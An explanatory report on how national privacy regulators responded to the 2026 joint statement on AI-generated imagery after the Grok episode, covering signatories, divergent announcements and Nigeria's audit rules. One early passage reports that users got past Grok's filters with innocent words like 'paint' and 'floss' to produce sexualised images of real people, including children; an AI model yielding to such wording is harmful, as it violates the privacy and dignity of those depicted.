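# How national regulators followed up the 2026 joint statement on AI-generated imagery

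## The joint statement, who signed it and what privacy regulators can do

Sixty-one privacy regulators published the Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy on 23 February 2026. The short text covers AI systems that make realistic pictures and videos of real, recognisable people without their knowledge or consent. Most signatories are data protection authorities, public bodies that supervise how organisations handle personal information. Britain has the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Ireland the Data Protection Commission (DPC), Nigeria the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) and Canada the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC).

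A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual pictures of a person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Nudification tools produce the synthetic kind from an ordinary photograph. Small websites and apps had offered such tools for years. The Joint Statement followed an episode in which users got much the same result from a chatbot on one of the world's largest social platforms.

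### How Grok's image tools developed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the chatbot Grok in November 2023. People can use it on its own website and app, in a chat window inside the social platform X, or by addressing the account @Grok in a thread on X. Pictures from the website, the app and the chat window stay private unless the user shares them. @Grok posts its pictures in the thread, where anyone who can read the thread sees them.

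The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), dated each change to Grok's image tools. (PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.) Grok could first make images in August 2024, using another company's model and only inside X. In December 2024 xAI switched to its own model, Aurora. In March 2025 it let the @Grok account make images on request, and about a month later edit existing ones. Grok Imagine replaced Aurora in July 2025 and was better at preserving the original face in edited pictures. On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

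Within days, users were using @Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. According to the two companies, these users got past the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". On 28 December the companies began to investigate, and @Grok posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. On 8 January 2026 xAI blocked such requests to @Grok and limited that account's image tools to X Premium subscribers. On 14 January it extended the block to the chat window in X and to Grok's own site and app. By outside estimates, users made millions of images in the meantime.

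The new button probably made image editing far more visible, but it does not explain the whole episode. It sent users to Grok's own site, while most of the trouble that the OPC described arose through @Grok, which had already been able to edit photographs for eight months, since about April.

Governments reacted before the privacy regulators issued their joint statement. Mondaq's *International Regulators Draw the Line on AI-Generated Explicit Imagery* reports that Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and that Malaysia and Indonesia had by then become the first countries to block Grok. The OPC opened its own cases on 15 January. According to Jahangir's *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (2026), investigations were under way in at least eight countries by late February.

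### Why a fake picture can fall under privacy law

Privacy laws can cover a picture of something that never happened because they generally apply to information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. A false entry in a credit file is still about the person it names. Likewise, a fabricated nude is about the person whose face it shows, which is how the OPC read Canadian law in the Grok case. The photograph uploaded to the tool is personal information too. Someone posted it for work or to share a holiday with friends, and a company's system then used it for a purpose the person in it never agreed to.

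Privacy law is only one way to address this harm. Prosecutors can charge people who make or share such images where doing so is a crime. Online safety regulators such as Ofcom ask whether a platform assessed and reduced the risk of harmful content. Data protection authorities ask whether the company had any right to use the person's information in this way. Owen Bennett, a platform regulation specialist whom Jahangir interviewed, expects some companies to face both kinds of regulator over the same failure. He thinks privacy regulators have the advantage of older rules and more experience enforcing them.

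### What the signatories ask for

The European Data Protection Supervisor, a signatory, hosts the full text as a PDF, EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). The statement fits on two pages without the list of names. It opens with concern about image and video generation "integrated into widely accessible social media platforms", a phrase that fits Grok closely. It also mentions defamatory depictions and "other harmful content featuring real individuals", so its scope is wider than sexual images.

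The signatories then remind organisations that existing law, including data protection and privacy law, applies to anyone who develops or uses an AI system that generates content. This covers both the company that trains a model and the business that builds the model into its own product. The signatories add that making non-consensual intimate imagery can be a crime in many jurisdictions.

Four principles follow:

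- Organisations should put in place robust safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against the generation of non-consensual intimate imagery and other harmful material, above all where children appear in it.
- They should be open about what their systems can do, what safeguards exist, which uses are acceptable and what happens to people who misuse the tools.
- They should give individuals an effective and accessible way to ask for the removal of harmful content that involves their personal information, and respond rapidly.
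- They should address the particular risks to children with stronger safeguards, and with clear information suited to the age of the child and to parents, guardians and teachers.

The safeguards matter most because they are the only general measure that operates before a picture exists. Removal on request helps only people who know about the picture. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, likewise criticizes EU law for taking effect after the harm and relying on victims to find and report the images.

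In the joint statement's last substantive passage, the regulators say they "aim to share information on their approaches", which can include enforcement, policy and education, as appropriate and as far as the law allows. They also call on companies to engage with regulators on their own initiative and build in safeguards from the outset.

### What the text leaves out

The Joint Statement is not legally binding. It uses "must" only once, in the reminder about existing law, and uses "should" for its four principles. A regulator that wants to act against a company therefore has to show that the company broke the regulator's own national or regional law. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Jahangir that EU law obliges the Union's privacy authorities to cooperate with one another, but that no international mechanism with legal effect binds the 61 signatories.

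The joint statement also sets no deadlines. It says a company that receives a removal request should "respond rapidly", which could mean an hour or a month. Shultz and colleagues point out that new rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to take down AI-generated intimate imagery within 48 hours. But neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor its Digital Services Act, the main EU law on online platforms, sets a fixed limit, so the EU signatories cannot take a deadline from those laws.

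The signatories name no company or product. One plausible reason is that several of them had open cases against X and xAI at the time, and a regulator that publicly judges a company before finishing its investigation risks a legal challenge. The general wording also means that the statement applies equally to small, little-known nudification sites.

The signatories promise to exchange information about their "approaches", but they do not commit to joint enforcement. The officials who coordinated the text acknowledged to Jahangir that some laws restrict what authorities can share, such as personal data, but said regulators could discuss the vast majority of compliance work to some degree. Stronger tools exist between some authorities. The *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation* (2026), published three weeks before the Joint Statement by the European Data Protection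 Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, reviews the binding and "soft law" instruments that regulators can use to work across borders, none of which the Joint Statement invokes.

Zanfir-Fortuna nonetheless finds the Joint Statement valuable. She thinks it shows that the authorities consider the problem serious under privacy law and are willing to act, and she notes that voluntary cooperation has worked before, even when it ended in separate national cases. This is a reasonable case for the Joint Statement as a signal, but its value as one depends on what the signatories do next.

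### The Global Privacy Assembly and its working group

The Joint Statement came out of the Global Privacy Assembly, the international forum of data protection authorities. In *GPA 2025* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum put the assembly's membership at over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, chairs the assembly, and the Philippine regulator provides its secretariat, according to the assembly's *GPA Newsletter* (2026). Dufresne also signed the statement for Canada, and his office investigated Grok.

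The Assembly's International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group coordinated the joint statement. The group has been permanent since 2019 and is meant to help regulators share information on current problems, especially investigations of multinational companies. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) names the regulators of Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway as co-chairs, with Guernsey as secretariat since January 2025. Members can discuss cases confidentially in closed sessions, which have previously covered TikTok and ChatGPT. The group also keeps a map of cases with cross-border effects and a handbook on how to cooperate.

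The group has followed up a joint statement before. In August 2023 twelve members signed one on data scraping, the automated copying of personal information from websites. The group then met social media companies to discuss what they were doing about scraping, and in October 2024, fourteen months after the first statement, sixteen authorities signed a concluding statement with more detailed guidance. At the same pace, a follow-up on AI imagery would appear in April 2027, although the 2026 statement does not promise one. The 2026 statement has 61 signatories, far more than either scraping statement had.

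The Joint Statement speaks only for the authorities that signed it. It is not a resolution of the Global Privacy Assembly, whose members adopt resolutions at the annual conference, and it came out between conferences. The Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* lists three from Seoul in 2025, on training data for AI models, human oversight of AI decisions and digital education. The next conference took place in Brussels in November 2026. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) mentions deepfakes among the themes of the week, but the resolutions it describes were on privacy-enhancing technologies and the use of AI with children's data in education.

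### The 61 signatories

Jahangir's headline has regulators in "61 countries" backing the text. The figure counts authorities, and some countries have several on the list.

| Kind of body | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| National | 41 | Albania, Andorra, Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Canada, Colombia, Croatia, Cyprus, Ecuador, France, Germany, Ghana, Iceland, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Kosovo, Malta, Mauritius, Mexico, Monaco, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Panama, Peru, Philippines, Poland, Portugal, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom, Uruguay |
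| Regional or local | 12 | Alberta, British Columbia, Newfoundland and Labrador, Quebec (Canada); State of Mexico, Nuevo León (Mexico); Basque Country, Catalonia (Spain); Abu Dhabi, Dubai (United Arab Emirates); City of Buenos Aires (Argentina); Queensland (Australia) |
| Territories with their own regulator | 6 | Bermuda, Gibraltar, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Isle of Man, Jersey |
| EU level | 2 | European Data Protection Board, European Data Protection Supervisor |

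National authorities from 41 countries signed the joint statement. Australia, Spain and the United Arab Emirates are represented only by regional bodies, and China only by Hong Kong, which brings the total to 45 countries. Just over half of the 41 are European, eight are Latin American and six are African.

National authorities from 13 of the 27 EU member states signed the statement. The other 14 states are linked to it indirectly, because Anu Talus signed as chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), according to the Board's announcement, *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. This is weaker than a national authority's own signature, because the Board issues guidelines and settles disputes between national authorities but does not investigate companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and has no authority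 over a private company like xAI.

No American federal or state body signed the statement. This is the most consequential absence, since xAI has its headquarters in the United States. Zanfir-Fortuna attributes it to the lack of a federal privacy law, which leaves the country without a federal data protection regulator.

The national regulators of Australia and Spain did not sign the joint statement. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authorities adopted joint statement on AI generated imagery* (2026) lists both countries as participants, but only Queensland's authority signed from Australia, and only the Basque and Catalan authorities from Spain. These three mainly supervise public bodies in their own regions, so their signatures add little pressure on a foreign technology company. Both national regulators signed the concluding statement on data scraping in 2024, and the Australian one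 submitted the Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which deals with the training of AI models, so their absence should not be read as indifference. Japan is also missing from the signatories, as are Malaysia and Indonesia, the first countries to block Grok.

### From advice to fines

Each signatory's powers over companies depend on its domestic law, but all of them can at least issue advice. The working group's co-chairs told Jahangir that Hong Kong's regulator published guidance for the public on using AI chatbots safely, and that its work helped to inspire a joint advisory on AI-generated imagery from Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. Regulators can publish advice quickly and at little cost, but companies don't have to follow it.

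Canada's federal privacy commissioner can investigate, publish findings and make recommendations. In the Grok case, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that X and xAI suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies replied that a suspension was unwarranted, and the tool remained available.

Authorities that apply the GDPR have stronger powers. They can order a company to change or stop what it does with personal data, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the ICO has similar powers. Within the EU, the "one-stop shop" rule gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. For X that is Ireland's DPC, which had opened an investigation into Grok by late February. The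 other twelve EU national signatories would therefore have a smaller role than the DPC in any GDPR case against X.

Even a fine can be hard to collect. Clearview AI, an American company that gathered photographs of faces from the web to build a search tool, faced parallel investigations in Britain, Canada, Australia and several EU countries. It left the Canadian market, and a £7.5 million fine in Britain was still before the courts in February 2026. Zanfir-Fortuna calls the affair "a cautionary tale", because enforcement abroad is close to impossible without help from authorities in the company's home country. X is easier to reach because it has a presence in Ireland, while Clearview said it had none in Europe. Many nudification sites are more like Clearview in this respect. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm they studied occurs on small sites, often offshore.

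### February or March?

The joint statement was released on 23 February 2026, according to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) in its own notice, *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). Some reports date it to March because the NDPC publicised its part on 3 March, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria Data Protection Commission endorsed joint statement on AI generated imagery* (2026). On 4 March, TechAfrica News' *Nigeria Leads Global Effort on Responsible AI and Privacy Protection* (2026) presented the statement as a collaboration that the NDPC had just announced with 60 other authorities.

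Nigeria had already signed by 23 February 2026, although the publicity about its signing came in March. The ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), a notice from 23 February, gives the number of signatories as 61, a total the list reaches only if Nigeria is included.

The eight-day difference is small, but it matters because the order of events determines which actions could be attributed to the Joint Statement. Ofcom and the OPC had opened their cases more than five weeks before it appeared, so it cannot have prompted them. A regulator's step after 23 February may have been influenced by the statement, the Grok episode itself or plans that predate both, and the date alone does not show which.

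## What the signatories said in public: the UK, Nigeria and others

Many signatories announced the Joint Statement on 23 February in nearly the same words. The regulators of Malta, Gibraltar, Switzerland, Guernsey, Jersey, Belgium and Alberta, the ICO and the European Data Protection Supervisor all used a shared press text, recognisable by the phrase "the united position of 61 authorities". The working group that coordinated the Joint Statement probably circulated this text. The signatures already show that these authorities agreed, so their announcements are informative only where they wrote their own text or changed the common wording.

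### The shared press text and the translations

Malta's regulator published the press text without adding anything, and Gibraltar's inserted only its own name. The text gives the four principles almost word for word, but omits the Joint Statement's reminder that AI systems must comply with existing law and its warning that making non-consensual intimate imagery can be a crime. A company that read only the Maltese notice could easily miss that regulators think the law already binds it. The press text also mentions harm only to children, whereas the Joint Statement raises concerns about "children and other vulnerable groups".

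Switzerland's Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC) added one sentence of its own above the press text. In that sentence, *Joint statement on AI-generated images* (2026) wrongly says that the FDPIC signed together with "sixty other national data protection authorities". Only 40 of the other signatories are national bodies. The Belgian DPA's *Privacy Risks of AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) adds a clause saying that privacy-friendly AI and the protection of minors' data are important concerns for the authority.

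The Polish regulator, UODO, translated the Joint Statement as *Wspólne oświadczenie w sprawie obrazów generowanych przez sztuczną inteligencję i ochrony prywatności* (2026). A translation helps local companies more than a link to an English PDF, but it can also shift the meaning. In the English text, the authorities aim to share information on "enforcement, policy and education". The Spanish version, the Government of Peru's *Comunicado conjunto sobre las imágenes generadas por IA* (2026), translates "enforcement" as *seguimiento*, which means follow-up or monitoring, so its readers get a milder idea of what the regulators may do together.

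Elsewhere the Peruvian version is stricter than the original. The English text calls for a way for people to request the removal of "harmful content" involving their personal information. The Spanish text omits "harmful", so it covers any content related to a person's information. The English text also calls for safeguards "from the outset", while the Spanish text calls for them throughout the personal data processing cycle. These differences don't change Peruvian law, but the two versions set somewhat different expectations for companies.

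### William Malcolm's comment for the ICO

William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, signed the Joint Statement for Britain. The ICO used only the opening paragraph of the press text and followed it with a comment from him. In his view, the benefits of AI should not come with fears for one's "identity, dignity or safety", and everybody has a right to expect AI systems to treat their personal data with respect. He also said responsible innovation means putting people first, which involves anticipating the risks and building in safeguards that ensure "autonomy, transparency, and control".

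Malcolm also said that the successful adoption of AI depends on public trust, and that joint initiatives show a global commitment to high standards of data protection and help provide "regulatory certainty". The ICO expects those who develop and deploy AI to act responsibly. Where it finds they have not met their obligations, he said, "we will take action to protect the public".

"Dignity" and "safety" come from the last sentence of the Joint Statement, in which the signatories ask organisations not to let technology advance at the expense of "privacy, dignity, safety, and other fundamental rights". Malcolm kept both words but replaced "privacy" with "identity". The ICO did not explain the change, which may be stylistic, but "identity" widens the subject.

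Most of the alarm about Grok concerned sexual images, where the wrong is easy to describe as exposure or humiliation. But a person's identity can be at stake even when nothing in the picture is indecent. If a fake video shows a family doctor recommending a diet pill, her patients may think no worse of her, but someone has used her face and voice to endorse a product without her agreement. In this reading, "identity" means control of one's own likeness. Malcolm may also have been thinking of a more obvious danger, such as fraudsters impersonating people with cloned faces and voices.

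The Joint Statement can cover the doctor's case as "other harmful content featuring real individuals", provided that someone shows harm. Control of one's likeness does not depend on harm in the same way. English courts have long declined to recognise a general right to one's own image. Data protection law is therefore one of the few routes to that kind of control in Britain, because it requires a company to have a lawful reason for using someone's information.

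The Philippine regulator, another signatory, later made the argument explicit. According to MLex's *Philippines' privacy watchdog warns over AI likenesses* (2026), the regulator warned in August that putting real people's faces and likenesses into AI-generated images or videos counts as processing personal data under the country's Data Privacy Act. Anyone who does so without a lawful basis may face criminal, civil and administrative liability. Malcolm made no such legal claim and named no British statute.

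"Autonomy" and "control" are also Malcolm's additions, while transparency is one of the four principles. Removal on request gives people control only after an image has been made. Control beforehand would mean letting people decide whether a tool may alter their photographs at all, and Malcolm did not say how a company should arrange that. His phrase "regulatory certainty" also seems too strong for a text without deadlines.

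His promise of action goes further than the Joint Statement, which contains no threat of enforcement. It is still conditional, and Malcolm did not mention that the ICO was already investigating X and xAI over Grok. Tabahriti and Young's Reuters report, *UK privacy watchdog warns over AI-generated images in joint statement*, quoted the Joint Statement but left out Malcolm and his promise.

### Nigeria's website notice and press statement

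The NDPC announced its signature in two texts with very different tones. In the notice on its website, it called the Joint Statement a "global directive", but the 61 signatories have no authority as a group to issue directives. "Global" also overstates the statement's reach, since no American federal or state body signed it.

Nigerian companies have a particular reason to misread the word "directive", because the NDPC issues its own directives. Its General Application and Implementation Directive sets out rules under the country's data protection act that companies in Nigeria have to follow. A compliance officer in Lagos could reasonably assume that a "global directive" is a binding international rule.

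The NDPC also strengthened other parts of the text. The signatories say what organisations "should" do, while the NDPC wrote of "demanding" it. It changed the reminder that AI systems must be developed and used "in accordance with" the law to require "strict accordance". The Joint Statement asks companies to respond rapidly to removal requests, which a company could do by rapidly refusing them. The Nigerian notice refers to mechanisms for "the rapid removal of harmful personal content", which leaves less room for refusal.

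The NDPC's notice addresses its expectations only to "AI developers", while the Joint Statement also covers organisations that use AI systems. That omission matters in Nigeria, where far more businesses presumably use image generators than build them. The notice mentions the risks to children but leaves out the Joint Statement's special safeguards for them and its plan for regulators to share information.

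The press statement of 3 March is worded more carefully. Babatunde Bamigboye, the NDPC's head of legal, enforcement and regulations, signed it, and the Nigerian business site Nairametrics quoted from it in *NDPC joins 60 global DPAs to tackle AI-generated image abuse*. In the statement, the NDPC "endorses" the Joint Statement, which "calls on" organisations to introduce safeguards, be transparent, provide ways to remove content and comply fully with data protection law. The NDPC presented its endorsement as a sign of Nigeria's growing alignment with international efforts, and said the spread of realistic image tools calls for stronger regulatory vigilance.

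Unlike most other signatories, the NDPC attached a domestic step to its announcement. Its national commissioner, Vincent Olatunji, had directed that the audit returns larger data-handling organisations file under the national act would serve as a benchmark for responsible use of AI. Tech Digest's *NDPC joins 60 global regulators to endorse AI imagery privacy protection* describes the same instruction. Both outlets also mention an investigation that the NDPC opened in February into Temu, a Chinese shopping platform. That case is not a response to the Joint Statement, because it concerns Temu's handling of data on about 12.7 million people in Nigeria and does not involve generated images.

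Like Nigeria, Argentina publicised its February signature in March. On 12 March, the government announced its agency's signature, according to *Joint statement by the AAPI and international authorities on privacy* (2026), a circular from the law firm Beccar Varela. The circular's list of signatories is unreliable. It includes China, although only Hong Kong's regulator took part, and omits Ireland, Panama and Poland.

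### Promises to cooperate and claims to have led

The Joint Statement's weakest promise is on cooperation, and several signatories made it sound stronger in public. The statement says that signatories "aim to share" information on their approaches, as far as the law allows. Guernsey's Office of the Data Protection Authority (ODPA) wrote in *Guernsey joins International Data Protection Authorities in signing Joint Statement* that they "commit to sharing" it, and left out the legal limits. The ODPA is the working group's secretariat, so it knew the original wording well. The local business site Channel Eye repeated the stronger version three days later.

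The EDPB announced that the signatories "will join efforts". The Joint Statement partly supports this, as it mentions a "shared commitment and joint effort", but it does not say what the effort involves beyond exchanging information.

In public, the EDPB described companies' duties more weakly than the Joint Statement did. It cut each principle to a few words, so the principle of offering a way to request removal and responding rapidly became mechanisms "to protect individuals". It also left out the sentence on criminal offences and did not mention the GDPR. It linked its signature to the part of its 2026–2027 work programme that deals with global dialogue on data protection, which suggests that it treated the Joint Statement mainly as a matter of international relations.

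Several authorities also claimed a leading part in the initiative. On 23 February, Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) wrote in *AI-Generated Harmful Imagery Raises Concerns Worldwide* (2026) that the working group had initiated the text. A day later, PCPD's *Reaching Out to the Community* (2026), an account of a radio interview with Commissioner Ada Chung, said that the office itself had "initiated the joint action" as co-chair of the group. OlarteMoure's *Misuse of AI to generate non-consensual intimate images* (2026), a law firm summary that calls the Joint Statement an "international alert", says that Colombia's regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, "led an initiative" within the same group. Guernsey's commissioner, Brent Homan, said his office was privileged to have had the opportunity to coordinate the Joint Statement.

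All three authorities co-chair the working group, so their claims may be compatible. The claims do not establish who proposed the text, but they show that the regulators wanted the public to associate them with it. The regulators are unlikely to have competed for the credit if they expected the subject to embarrass them.

English readers learned of South Korea's announcement from an Asia Business Daily article, *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns*. The article opens with Grok, which the signatories had avoided naming. The reporter may have added the reference, since Song Kyunghee, who chairs the Personal Information Protection Commission, mentions only technologies "such as deepfakes" in her quoted comment. She promised to work with other countries on the risks and to "continue to take the lead" in creating conditions for people to trust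 AI.

### How other regulators described the harm

Philippe Dufresne's comment for Canada comes closest to a legal argument. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Global joint statement by data protection and privacy authorities on AI-generated imagery* (2026), he said that using personal information to create such images poses serious risks to people's "fundamental right to privacy". He identified the problem as the use of the information, which Canadian privacy law regulates. He mentioned images and video in general before intimate ones.

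Alexander White, Queensland's privacy commissioner, called the practice a "misuse of personal information" that can cause victims reputational and emotional harm through cyber-bullying and exploitation (OIC Queensland, *Data protection authorities issue joint statement on AI-generated imagery and privacy concerns*, 2026). The Joint Statement mentions bullying and exploitation but not emotional harm. White added that AI systems must not encroach on people's privacy rights, dignity and safety. He cited no Queensland law, and his office reproduced the whole Joint Statement with the list of signatories after his comments.

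In an interview for Guernsey Press' *ODPA joins global push to tackle harm of AI images* (2026), Homan said that people have manipulated photographs for years, but the results are now more believable. He gave a magazine cover of a shirtless Donald Trump on a polar bear as an example of obvious satire, and said that regulators want to address less clear cases.

This works for a forged speech or a false news picture but fits nudification badly. A fake nude of a schoolgirl can humiliate her even if every classmate knows a computer made it. Dufresne's account covers her case better, because it does not depend on whether anyone believes the image. Malcolm's "identity" does too, if he meant control of one's likeness.

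The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner published two notices on the day. One was a copy of the Joint Statement, and the other followed the press text with a list of the office's own activities. AI is among the office's strategic priorities for 2026 to 2028, with a focus on schools, and the office promised "strong enforcement action where risks to children are identified". It also described a programme that teaches young people about the risks of sharing personal information. In Channel Eye's *Guernsey and Jersey data protection authorities sign global AI imagery statement* (2026), Commissioner Paul Vane said that AI tools were already harming real people and that the island owed it to its young people to teach them to use AI "ethically and safely". The Joint Statement holds the companies that make and use the tools responsible, and Vane shifted part of that responsibility to the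 people who type the requests.

### Which signatories cited their own law

The Joint Statement's central claim is that existing law applies to AI image tools. Few signatories backed that claim at the time by naming the law they meant.

Alberta's regulator, the Alberta OIPC (2026), listed seven pieces of its earlier work on AI, from November 2023 to December 2025, and named three provincial laws in connection with them. The list includes comments on AI in healthcare, a submission to a review of the province's private-sector privacy law and guidance on tools that write up doctors' notes. None of the items is about images of people, and most are advice to the provincial government on what new rules should contain. The office was arguing for better law rather than telling companies that the present law covers them.

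On 23 February, Chung, of Hong Kong's privacy regulator (PCPD), only reminded organisations to comply with "applicable data protection and privacy laws". A month later, she was more specific in an article for *Hong Kong Lawyer*. According to the summary in PCPD's *Promoting AI Security* (2026), she wrote that the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance applies whenever someone collects and uses personal data to make a deepfake.

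| What the signatory published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| The Joint Statement or press text, with no comment of substance | Gibraltar, Malta, Peru, Poland, Switzerland, European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Comments or plans of its own, but no domestic law by name | Belgium, Canada, Guernsey, Jersey, Queensland, South Korea, United Kingdom, European Data Protection Board |
| A domestic law by name | Alberta (23 February), Nigeria (3 March), Hong Kong (26 March), Philippines (August) |

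The Philippine regulator issued its warning separately, nearly six months after the Joint Statement, so the warning belongs in the table only as evidence of how the regulator interprets Philippine law.

New Zealand shows why a regulator might prefer not to say much about its own statute. Its privacy commissioner's office stayed close to the wording of the joint statement, according to RNZ's *AI and privacy* (2026), and Commissioner Michael Webster had recently said that the country's privacy laws needed modernising. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, told RNZ that a tribunal can award compensation for breaches of the Privacy Act, but that the sums would not usually matter to a huge technology company. She welcomed the international conversation among regulators but thought any real change would have to come from Parliament.

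### Priorities, claimed powers and action

The announcements are fairly good evidence of regulators' priorities. Nearly all of them mention children, and Jersey and Belgium tied the subject to work they already considered important. The announcements also show what powers regulators believe they have. Hong Kong's commissioner, for example, has told the city's lawyers that the privacy ordinance covers the making of deepfakes. A victim can now quote her, and her office would find it awkward to reject a complaint on the ground that the picture is fake.

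The signatories' public statements are poor evidence of action. When Canada's federal commissioner published his comment, his office was already investigating Grok, but the news release did not mention the investigation. Jersey's regulator sounded more active because it promised strong enforcement, but it named no case.

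## Guidance and supervision in Nigeria, the UK and elsewhere

Regulators can influence a company without opening a formal case against it. They can require regular reports, discuss a product with its maker before launch, ask for changes or advise the public. Nigeria relies mainly on reports, while Britain and Ireland hold talks with the largest AI developers. Most of these arrangements predate the Joint Statement and deal with personal data in general, so they apply only partly to AI-generated images.

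### Nigeria's data protection act and directive

Nigeria's National Assembly enacted the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* in June 2023. The Act applies to organisations operating in the country and to foreign ones that handle the personal data of people there. It therefore formally covers a nudification site run from abroad, although the NDPC could find it as hard to collect a fine as other regulators did with Clearview AI.

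Several of the Act's general rules fit generated images:

- An organisation needs a person's consent or another lawful basis to use their data. It can't rely on its own "legitimate interests" if the person would not reasonably expect the use, which should rule out nudification.
- Personal data must be accurate and "not misleading". A realistic picture of something that never happened is hard to square with this rule, at least if nothing marks the picture as fake.
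- An organisation that plans something likely to create a high risk for people must first carry out a privacy impact assessment, which describes the risks and the measures against them. If the risk remains high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the NDPC before it starts.
- Where an organisation relies on consent to use a child's data, a parent or guardian has to give it, and the organisation must check ages.
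- People can have their data erased "without undue delay". The Act, like the Joint Statement, sets no number of hours.

The Act exempts purely personal or household use unless it violates someone's right to privacy. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate probably can't rely on the exemption, even if he shows the picture to no one.

The NDPC sets out the details in its General Application and Implementation Directive. The regulator published the directive, which has 52 articles and ten schedules, on 20 March 2025, according to Mondaq's *Review of the NDPA General Application and Implementation Directive GAID 2025*. It took effect on 19 September that year and replaced rules from 2019, according to Mondaq's *Are You GAID 2025 Ready*.

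According to Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *NDPC Joins 60 Global Data Authorities to Tackle Privacy Risks*, the directive requires organisations to build privacy protection into their systems from the design stage. For an image generator, this would mean deciding early whether the tool should accept photographs of real people. xAI, by contrast, tightened its filters in January 2026, after users had got past them.

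Article 10 of the directive also requires regular audits. UUBO (2026), a Nigerian law firm, explains that these should look for risks in an organisation's people, processes and technology, and that their frequency depends on the level of risk. Where personal data is accessible through online systems, organisations should audit "as frequently as possible".

### Who files an audit return and what it contains

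Larger organisations file a compliance audit return with the NDPC each year. Vincent Olatunji, the national commissioner, said in March that these returns would serve as a benchmark for responsible use of AI. The duty to file falls on organisations "of major importance", a status that depends on how many people's data they handle and on the value or significance of that data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*.

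The directive divides these organisations into three tiers. The details below come from two client notes by the Nigerian law firm Templars, *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026) and *NDPC Issues the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Yearly duty | Filing fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-high | Banks, telecoms companies, insurers, multinationals, developers and owners of public social media apps, and anyone handling data on more than 5,000 people in six months | Audit return | ₦500,000 to ₦1,000,000 |
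| Extra-high | Government departments, universities, hospitals, microfinance banks, and anyone handling data on 1,000 to 5,000 people in six months | Audit return | ₦100,000 to ₦250,000 |
| Ordinary-high | Other organisations of major importance | Renewal of registration, no return | None for a return |

The thresholds are low. A supermarket with a loyalty card could easily pass 5,000 people in six months, so most consumer businesses large enough to offer an image generator would have to file. The top tier also appears to include X, because it owns a public social media app.

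A return is due by 31 March and covers the previous calendar year. The organisation must file it through a firm that the NDPC has licensed to do compliance work. According to Templars, the audit covers five areas: governance, data security, accountability and risk evaluation, transfers of data abroad, and outside companies that process data for the organisation.

None of the five headings is specifically about AI. An image generator would fit under risk evaluation, or under outside companies if the organisation rents the model, but an organisation could cover both headings at length and hardly mention the generator. The NDPC can fix this, because the Act lets it prescribe what the returns contain. Until it asks specific questions about AI, the returns will be a poor fit for what Digital Policy Alert describes as the "primary yardstick" of responsible AI use.

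The timing also limits what the NDPC can learn from the returns so far. Olatunji's direction became public on 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline for returns covering 2025. The first returns to cover the months after the Joint Statement are due on 31 March 2027.

In a feature for the African technology site ITEdgeNews, Osasome calls the direction a clear shift from advice to "measurable, enforceable compliance". That seems premature. Larger organisations already had to file returns, and the direction changed what the NDPC plans to look for in them.

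Another weakness is that the organisation being checked supplies the information and chooses the licensed firm that files its return. Templars, which advises companies on the rules, is itself licensed and offers to help clients file. A firm that wants to keep a client has little reason to look hard for ways to misuse the client's new image tool. Company accounts have long had the same problem, and it doesn't make the returns worthless.

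### What the NDPC can do with a return

A return that reveals a problem can lead to an investigation. The Act allows the NDPC to open one on its own initiative if it has reason to believe an organisation has broken the law or is likely to. It can then summon people for questioning and demand documents.

If the NDPC is satisfied that a violation is likely, it can issue a compliance order, which may be a warning, an instruction to comply or an order to stop. Ignoring the order is a crime, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison or both. If a company commits the offence, its senior officers are also liable unless they can prove that they did not consent to it and took care to prevent it.

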